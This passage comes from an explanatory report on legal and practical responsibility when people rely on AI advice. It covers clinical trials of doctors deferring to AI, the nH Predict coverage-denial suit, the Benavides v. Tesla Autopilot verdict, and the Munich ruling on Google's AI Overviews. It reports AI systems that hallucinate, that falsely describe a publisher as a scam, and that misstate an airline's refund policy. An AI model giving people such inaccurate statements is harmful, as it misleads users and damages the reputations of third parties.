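| Doctor right at first | 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Doctor wrong at first | 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | 44 stayed wrong |

In this study, doctors erred more often by overruling correct AI advice than by following wrong advice. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer after wrong advice 17 times.

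When the AI was wrong, its advice accounted for only 17 of the doctors' 61 final errors, or 28%. The doctors had already made the other 44 before seeing the advice. This share is far below the 60% in the example. The AI tended to fail on hard questions, which the doctors alone got wrong 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the rest. Planted errors may not follow this pattern, so trials that use them may overstate how often an AI's own mistakes change the result. But these doctors had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them harder to sway.

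Doctors who had been right also gave up their answer more often when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they judged that none of the citations supported it. Doctors had some reason to trust the citations, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others. But the citations were not assigned at random, and a doctor who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in them.

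Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. When 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, wrong AI predictions barely affected their accuracy. However, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so they had few right answers to lose. Xu's explanation for the result, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, is that experts can test an AI's reasoning against what they know, while for less experienced people the reasoning may become part of the evidence. Medical students given the same task did rely on the AI more. Members of the public, who had an easier task and were right about 70% of the time without the AI, lost 21 percentage points of accuracy when a language model explained a wrong prediction and 15 when they saw only the prediction.

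When doctors see the AI's advice also seems to matter. Among doctors who received language-model explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its advice before forming their own view. This share measures deference only roughly, because it includes doctors who would have missed the AI's two or three errors anyway.

Doctors can still oversee AI well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes another randomized trial, in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI's responses. They usually caught the hallucinations, and they made fewer errors overall with the AI's help.

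### How mock jurors judge the doctor

A doctor who follows or overrules an AI may have to defend that choice to a jury. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. If jurors judge the same way, the risk of liability would give doctors little reason to ignore an AI.

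In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, about 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. Disagreeing with the AI therefore raised the radiologist's legal risk more than agreeing lowered it.

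Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, either when it flagged a scan or when it cleared one, and this tended to help the radiologist. The participants read short summaries online, without opposing experts or deliberation, so the percentages are weak evidence about real verdicts. The effect of the error rates is easier to believe, because the usual accuracy figure can badly mislead a jury about a flag the radiologist ignored.

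A vendor's accuracy figure can hurt a doctor in court even if the figure is true and she never relied on it. For example, an AI that reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed, might flag 90 of the bleeds and wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,900 scans. It would be right on about 95% of scans, but 495 of its 585 flags, or about 85%, would be false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses a flag sounds much more reckless to a juror who has heard only that the AI is "95% accurate" than to one who knows that most of its flags are false.

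### The learned intermediary doctrine

A patient may also sue the maker of an AI for failing to warn of the AI's weaknesses. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts developed mainly for prescription drugs, the maker's duty to warn normally runs to the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows both the patient and the medicine and is supposed to weigh the risks. If the maker warned the doctor adequately, it has done its duty, even if the patient never heard the warning. If it didn't, the patient must usually still prove another counterfactual, that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision.

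The learned intermediary doctrine covers some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, so a doctor's inability to inspect an AI's reasoning doesn't necessarily rule out applying it to software. Doctors can prescribe those drugs sensibly because trials show how they affect particular kinds of patients. A doctor can use a warning that a drug is dangerous in kidney disease, and she could use a warning that an AI misses a quarter of fractures in children. She couldn't act on the warning "This system can make mistakes" without redoing the AI's work every time.

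The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, allows a maker to direct its warnings to health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If the maker knows or has reason to know that they won't be, it must warn the patient. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a federal appeals court required a warning to the recipient or a guardian because a nurse had given a polio vaccine at a public clinic without any doctor weighing the individual case. By the same reasoning, the doctrine fits an AI whose maker provides error rates for different kinds of patients or a useful signal of uncertainty in each case, but it fits poorly if the maker offers only a general disclaimer or the hospital leaves its doctors no time to check.

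Sales claims can also cancel a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a patient died after her doctor prescribed an antibiotic with a known fatal side effect. The California Supreme Court held that the jury could find the maker had promoted the drug so heavily that its printed warnings became ineffective. The doctor's negligence did not relieve the company of liability, because it was a foreseeable result of the promotion. An AI vendor that advertises near-perfect accuracy and puts "always verify" in the manual could face the same argument.

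### An economic model of checking

Legal doctrine aside, one can ask which rule would lead to the least harm at a reasonable cost. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), an economics paper presented at Toulouse, models an expert who must choose between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery. She can buy an AI's recommendation and then pay to verify it. The recommendation is always right unless the AI hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin flip, so an AI that hallucinates 20% of the time is right 90% of the time. The AI firm can spend money to reduce hallucinations, but the expert can't observe whether it has.

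In one of their illustrations, the risky option is worth 4 to the expert. For 30% of patients, it does harm worth 20 and she loses another 4 in reputation. Verifying subtracts 0.2 from her payoff and catches 80% of hallucinations.

If the expert is liable for the harm, the model's formulas imply that she verifies favorable recommendations when the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range she sticks to the safe option, and above it she follows the AI without checking. These choices are efficient, but the firm spends nothing on accuracy because buyers can't see an improvement and so won't pay more for it.

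If the firm is liable, it does invest, but in this example the expert never checks the AI's advice, because her reputation alone is not enough to make her careful. On balance, it is better to make the expert liable if the AI starts out right less than about 83% of the time, and the firm if it starts out better than that. The exact figure depends on invented numbers, but De Chiara and colleagues prove that, for risky activities in general, the firm should be liable once the technology is good enough. Making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads her to check and the checking is worthwhile.

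One compromise is to hold the firm liable only if the expert verified the output. This encourages her to check, but sometimes she will do so only to shift liability to the firm. If the AI is so good that she doesn't bother to check, the firm escapes liability and again has no reason to improve it. Courts would also need proof that she checked, and perhaps of what she found. Splitting the damages gives the expert some incentive to take care and the firm some incentive to improve the AI. As the expert's share increases, she takes more care and the firm invests less.

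The model's result changes if everyone can observe the AI's accuracy. The firm can then charge for improvements, and making the expert liable produces the right amount of both investment and checking. Independently tested error rates would therefore strengthen the case for making doctors pay rather than the vendor, and claims that nobody can verify weaken it.

The model also assumes that the expert knows how accurate the AI is on average. A real doctor might read a brochure and believe that an AI is right 96% of the time when it is right only 85% of the time. In the example above, she would then stop checking, even though she would have to pay for every injury, because she wouldn't know the risk she was taking.

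### nH Predict: "only a guide"

The doctors in these trials were free to disagree with the AI, but the two sides in the lawsuit over nH Predict dispute how free the insurer's staff were to do so. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the algorithm, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued in federal court in Minnesota. Their *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses UnitedHealth of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny elderly people care they were owed under their insurance. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth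 AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes the company's position that nH Predict served only as a clinical guide and that human reviewers made the coverage decisions.

The lawsuit is best known for its claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. According to Potter, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nobody reviewing the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90%. Private Medicare plans in general also lost more than 80% of appeals against denials in 2023. The 90% figure is good evidence that many of the appealed denials were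 wrong, but it doesn't measure the algorithm's accuracy.

Evidence about how staff used the predictions bears more directly on the company's defense. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. Applied to a single 20-day stay, that would leave less than five hours of leeway. Reviewers working under such a target could hardly treat the prediction as one opinion among several. Their approval would do little to break the causal chain, because the company had pressed them to give it. Since UnitedHealth is responsible for both the software and the reviewers, blaming the reviewers would not obviously reduce what it owes.

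On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim let part of the case go ahead (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). Federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims, but not the claims that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its own plan documents (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The plaintiffs therefore have to show that UnitedHealth broke a promise, not just that the algorithm was inaccurate.

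ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad range of documents about its use of AI in claims. According to Law360, they include records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgment. If the documents also show how long similar patients stayed before and after the 1% target, experts could estimate how much care the target took away across the whole group, even if they could never say what a reviewer would have decided for Lokken.

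The two sides were still arguing over the pleadings in August 2026. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defense, which bars damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier.

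## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides fault between driver and company

The nH Predict lawsuit has not reached a jury, but *Benavides v. Tesla* has. A federal jury in Miami had to decide what percentage of the fault for a death belonged to the driver and what percentage to Tesla, which makes the Autopilot driver-assistance software. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while a person watches the road and stands ready to take over, so the case concerns supervised automation rather than pure advice. Like a doctor checking an AI's summary, the driver has to spot the software's mistakes, but he may have only seconds to do it, and the car acts whether he spots them or not.

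### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. On the night of April 25, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road. Beth Bloom, the federal district judge who presided over the case, described what happened next in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), relying largely on facts both sides accepted.

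Autopilot was on, and its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator, which suspended the limit, and sped up to 62 mph while the car kept steering itself. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at that speed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert. The Tesla ran through the junction and hit the side of the Tahoe, pushing it into the two people beside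 it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He has never denied his part in the crash, but he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

### Two accounts of the cause

Angulo and Benavides's estate argued that Tesla had encouraged McGee to stop paying attention and then failed to protect anyone from the result. They alleged three main defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although its manual said Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads; it did too little to keep drivers attentive; and the car failed to brake for obstacles it had detected or warn McGee about them.

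The car's records supported the second complaint. Autopilot locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings, and Tesla called each lockout a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. On his last drive, he had already struck out once and was one chime away from a second strikeout.

The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla's marketing. The name "Autopilot" is a reliability claim without a number, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made more explicit ones. In 2016 he said that the car's radar would detect anything large or dense, and that the car would most likely brake to a complete stop if Autosteer was on. He also said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he said he would be shocked if human intervention wasn't making the cars less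 safe by the following year. But Tesla told drivers in the manual never to depend on the system.

There is little evidence that these claims influenced McGee himself. Nothing shows that he had heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think they had affected his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, one of which showed people driving with their hands off the wheel. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, admitted that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. The evidence that McGee overestimated the car is much stronger, wherever he got the idea. He knew it wasn't self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

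Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he was speeding in the dark with his eyes off the road. The company said no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, and Tesla said this showed he was in control. The same fact shows the weakness of a monitor that checks a driver's hands and not his eyes. Tesla also cited a Florida decision that a manufacturer isn't liable for merely giving someone "the opportunity to be careless". John Gardner's distinction between giving people an opportunity and giving them a reason applies here, because the plaintiffs used Tesla's marketing to argue that the company had given drivers a reason to relax.

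The two sides also disputed whether McGee had disabled automatic emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. They agreed that Autopilot stays on when a driver presses the pedal by up to 20%, and that McGee hadn't pressed it further. The facts were clearer in a fatal Texas crash described in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the pedal all the way down. A driver who presses lightly, as McGee did, may only want to go faster while the car keeps steering.

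### Would a better design have prevented the crash?

Each alleged defect needs its own but-for test. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on Card Sound Road, McGee would have had to steer, and he might not have dared to look down for so long. But drivers without Autopilot also drop their phones, and some have run that stop sign. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done.

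Whether stricter monitoring would have prevented the crash is also a guess. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, said that Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. Cummings thought that the changes Tesla made in a 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot on the day of the crash. The strikeout records make that plausible. But McGee would still have been driving home with his phone, and it is unclear whether he would have watched the road.

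Linking the crash to the missing alarm and braking requires much less guesswork about the driver's state of mind. Moore testified that if the car had braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles, the driver would have had time to avoid the crash or at least hit the Tahoe much more slowly. But it is doubtful that the lack of such a feature was a defect in 2019. According to Tesla, emergency braking systems at the time were designed to react only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, because reacting to everything else risked sudden stops for phantom obstacles. Tesla said the car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not control the car.

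The plaintiffs therefore had their best evidence of causation where their evidence of a defect was weakest. The reverse was true of their claim that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017, and a Cadillac already had them. Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and that only the Cadillac was restricted, because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. That is a fair point about industry practice, but the plaintiffs were asking Tesla to enforce a limit already in its own manual.

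### What the judge left to the jury

Before the trial, Tesla asked Bloom to rule that McGee was the sole cause. She refused, because under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and each must be substantial but need not be the main one. McGee's carelessness could also be a foreseeable result of the design, and if so, it would not be an intervening act that freed Tesla from liability.

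Tesla had relied partly on an industry standard that classes Autopilot as "Level 2" automation and makes the driver responsible for watching the road. McGee agreed that this was his job. But having a duty to prevent a crash is different from being its cause, and Bloom held that his admission did not make him solely responsible. She compared him to a ship's captain who is in charge of the voyage but believes his first mate can safely take over.

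The District Court also let the jury consider whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Tesla said everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which might not be obvious after so many claims about its abilities. It didn't matter here whether McGee had heard them, because the test is what a reasonable person would find obvious.

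The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. They did not mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention both, but McGee hadn't read it. In Florida that usually defeats a claim that a warning was inadequate, since a better one would have gone unread too. But the plaintiffs argued that the manual was hard to access on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read it.

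The judge did dismiss the negligent misrepresentation claim, which was the one aimed most directly at Tesla's statements. Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. This requirement seriously limits the use of reliability claims as a ground for liability, because the people harmed in a catastrophe will often be bystanders who never saw the advertisement. Tesla's statements could still count as evidence about the design, the warnings and whether the company deserved punishment.

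A user who believed the claims has a stronger case. Genesis Mendoza died in California in 2023 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire truck. His family's lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements had misled buyers. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the judge called the name misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Tesla settled confidentially before trial, so no jury decided whether the claims had contributed to his death.

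### The verdict in numbers

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It put total compensatory damages at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33% of the total, or about $42.6 million. Stempel reported for Reuters that $19.5 million of Tesla's share was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo.

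The other 67%, about $86 million, was McGee's share. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the plaintiffs couldn't collect his from Tesla.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. These applied to Tesla alone, so McGee's fault did not reduce them. Tesla, with a third of the fault, therefore owed about $243 million of the $329 million total, or nearly three-quarters.

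The percentages would have mattered even more if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the Tesla drivers. In most states, a driver who bears 67% of the fault recovers nothing. The maker can therefore owe either $243 million or nothing for the same product and the same mistakes, depending on who was hurt.

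### What a percentage of fault measures

Percentages of fault are used to divide damages, so they have to total 100. Tesla's 33% therefore does not mean that Autopilot caused a third of the crash. If the crash needed both McGee's inattention and a defect in the car, removing either would have prevented all of it. Each would then have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, for a total of 2.

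They also depend on how badly each party behaved. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* advises juries to consider the nature of each party's risky conduct, including how aware the party was of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

Suppose McGee had suffered a sudden, unforeseeable seizure instead of dropping his phone. If his foot had stayed on the pedal, the car would have hit the Tahoe at the same speed, and his physical part in the crash would have been the same, but he would not have been at fault. If the jury still blamed Tesla because the car didn't sound an alarm or brake, Tesla's share of the fault would rise from 33% to 100% without any change to its car or its conduct.

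The shares of fault also depend on which parties the jury is asked to consider. If the jury had given 20% of the fault to a county that had neglected the junction, McGee and Tesla would have split the remaining 80%, even though neither would have contributed any less to the crash.

The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault, not the probability that Tesla caused the injuries. The jurors could assign Tesla a share only after deciding that a defect or poor warning was more likely than not a substantial cause of the injuries. The figure also doesn't mean that a better design would prevent a third of such crashes, since estimating that would take data on many drivers. And because it covers all of Tesla's conduct, we can't tell from it how much weight the jurors gave to the name "Autopilot".

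### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. She said the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Stempel reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Those three states' attorneys general filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they ask it to strike the punitive damages or at least limit them to three times Tesla's 33% share of the compensatory damages, which they call the "net" damages.

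The word "net" determines whether the cap reduces the $200 million punitive award. A cap of three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, which would leave the award untouched. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million. Tesla had asked for a larger reduction in its own motion. It sought no punitive damages or, failing that, punitive damages no greater than its share of the compensatory damages, which it also wanted reduced by valuing the total losses at $69 million.

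| Possible outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| The same cap, with total losses cut to $69m | $22.8m | $22.8m | $45.5m |

Under the states' proposal, each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla would add about $1.3 million to the compensation it owes and nearly $3.9 million to the limit on punitive damages. Most of the total would then depend on a percentage that jurors chose by judgment, with no unit for measuring fault.

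Another group supporting Tesla makes a weaker argument from the same percentages. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group says the award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was, and a party with a third of the fault can still be reckless. If a drunk driver and a speeding driver collide and kill a pedestrian, the drunk driver's greater fault doesn't make the speeding driver any less reckless.

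Tesla has a better argument based on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Florida allows punitive damages in a car design case only if the defendant showed a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. The *Banner* court found that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted Autopilot, as Cadillac had restricted its own system. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was materially the same and that a federal court applying Florida law must reach the same result. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability, which requires only a substantial contribution.

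*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that the verdict will discourage innovation. It argues that Tesla fitted one safety feature and the jury punished the company for not fitting more. That worry is reasonable for braking that no car on the market could perform, but less convincing for a feature that may itself make drivers less attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, concluded years after the crash that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and that its name could lead them to trust it too much. The appeal was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

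### The 2023 verdict for Tesla

Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in California in October 2023. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway near Los Angeles and hit a tree, killing him and seriously injuring two passengers. Lee had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Tesla said it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on.

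The jurors decided nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect, so they never had to divide fault between Lee and Tesla. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly made part. In *Benavides*, Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim for lack of evidence, and the jury considered the design and warnings instead. The two verdicts are consistent because a car can be built as intended and still have a dangerous design.

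### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. That person typically has a formal duty to step in but little control over how the system behaves.

A common example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's investigation found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and that Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving,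 and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

Even so, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury divided the fault.

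Vasquez is an imperfect example, because she could have looked up and braked. But she had no say in the disabled automatic braking, the software or the decision to have one person do a monotonous task alone. The criminal case against her could not reflect this by assigning Uber a percentage of the guilt.

*Benavides* shows that a moral crumple zone is not inevitable, since the jury refused to put all the blame on the driver and assigned most of the damages to Tesla. But McGee still received two-thirds of the fault, and he had more control than Elish's term implies. He chose the speed, knew that he had to stop at the sign and had restarted Autopilot after many lockouts. Giving him most of the fault may be correct, in which case he was never in a moral crumple zone. Tesla's proposed outcome, with McGee as the sole cause, would fit the term better because it would ignore the company's own decisions.

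The verdict is also one of very few, since Tesla has usually settled such cases or had them dismissed. Shifting blame away from a driver takes evidence that the manufacturer often controls. At this trial, data from the car showed that it had detected the Tahoe and the stop sign. According to Electrek, Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it, and in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. Tesla had said in August that Bloom had already rejected the accusation of bad faith. Without such data, a jury would have had to rely mainly on McGee's account that he dropped his phone and looked down.

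## Chatbot answers and the warning that users should check them

Tesla defended Autopilot partly by pointing to a manual that told drivers never to depend on it. Companies that offer chatbots and AI search have a similar defense in their short notices telling users that AI can make mistakes. In 2026 Google argued before a regional court in Munich that users already know this and can check for themselves. The case concerned AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's ordinary search results. The court rejected the argument on May 28 (LG München I, 2026).

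### The Munich ruling

A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary sued over an AI overview that appeared in January when someone searched Google for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that combination. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do. The AI had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it linked to was a law firm's warning about those companies and did not mention the publishers.

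The publishers complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they completed. A search on February 10 produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

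Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that a search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because nobody could expect it to vet every page it finds. LG München I decided that this protection didn't extend to AI Overviews. The overview was in Google's own words and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have checked it against those pages without contacting anyone, whereas it can't easily find out whether a stranger's website is accurate. The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy, since they couldn't sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made.

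At the hearing, Google's lawyers added that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement through further research doesn't usually free whoever made it from liability. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read no further. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no note that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. The court said the feature would be much less useful if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and opened every link.

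The harm in this case was to the reputation of third parties. No reader of the overview sued, and the publishers didn't have to show that anyone had believed it or canceled an order. They also didn't have to show that Google was at fault, because they wanted an interim injunction rather than damages. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It attributed the statements to Google but didn't decide whether Google deserved blame or owed compensation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the court's theory of liability unusual, but not the falsehood itself.

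Google said on June 12 that it would appeal the German ruling, and called the errors "specific and narrow" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). As of early December, there were no reports of a decision on appeal.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of what users expect. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court dismissed the company's trademark and unfair competition claims. It held that a normally informed user recognizes an AI overview as a summary of search results, even without a disclaimer, and doesn't expect the search engine to create its own content.

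Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, finds the Berlin approach more realistic about how AI search works. But the cases raised different legal questions and had different facts. A user who expected a faithful summary would have been misled in the Munich case but not in the Berlin case, where the linked websites did compare the perfumes with imitations.

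### What a disclaimer tells the user

The warning that "AI can make mistakes" is a reliability claim, like a stated accuracy rate, but it is meant to reduce reliance on the product. It is almost impossible to prove false, because it is true whether the product gets one answer in a million wrong or one in two. Users therefore can't tell from it how much checking to do. "About one in ten of these answers is wrong" would be more useful, and a regulator could test it.

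The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's statement on the ruling. The company said that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate and that people can "dig deeper and verify". Both claims can be true, since a service that is right nine times in ten still needs checking, but the first discourages people from checking. If 91% of answers are right, a user who checks ten of them has about a 39% chance of finding no errors, and if she finds none, she may well stop checking.

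The 91% figure comes from a test of AI Overviews that the startup Oumi ran for the New York Times. The Decoder reports that the linked sources failed to support 56% of the correct answers. Out of 100 answers, then, about 40 would be right and supported, 51 right but unsupported, and 9 wrong. If a user follows the links and finds no support for an answer, the chance that it is wrong rises only from 9% to 15%, even if all the wrong answers also lack support. The user then has to do her own research to find out whether the answer is right. If the linked page contains the same error as the answer, following the link will only reassure her.

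Checking also takes the time that the product is supposed to save. If checking an answer takes three minutes and 9% of answers are wrong, a user spends about 33 minutes for each error she finds. That is well worth it before eating wild mushrooms, but not to settle a bet about a film. A warning to check answers is most reasonable when the stakes justify checking, a trustworthy source is easy to find, and the user has time to read the source.

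None of this helps someone in the Munich publishers' position. A shopper who reads that a publisher runs scams can buy elsewhere, so she has little reason to check whether this is true. The publisher has a strong reason to check but may never see what she read, because the system writes a new text for each search. A warning can fairly shift a risk onto a user who sees it and can act on it, but the publishers could neither see the warning nor act on it.

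### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a traveler who lost money by trusting a chatbot's answer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and Air Canada refused to pay.

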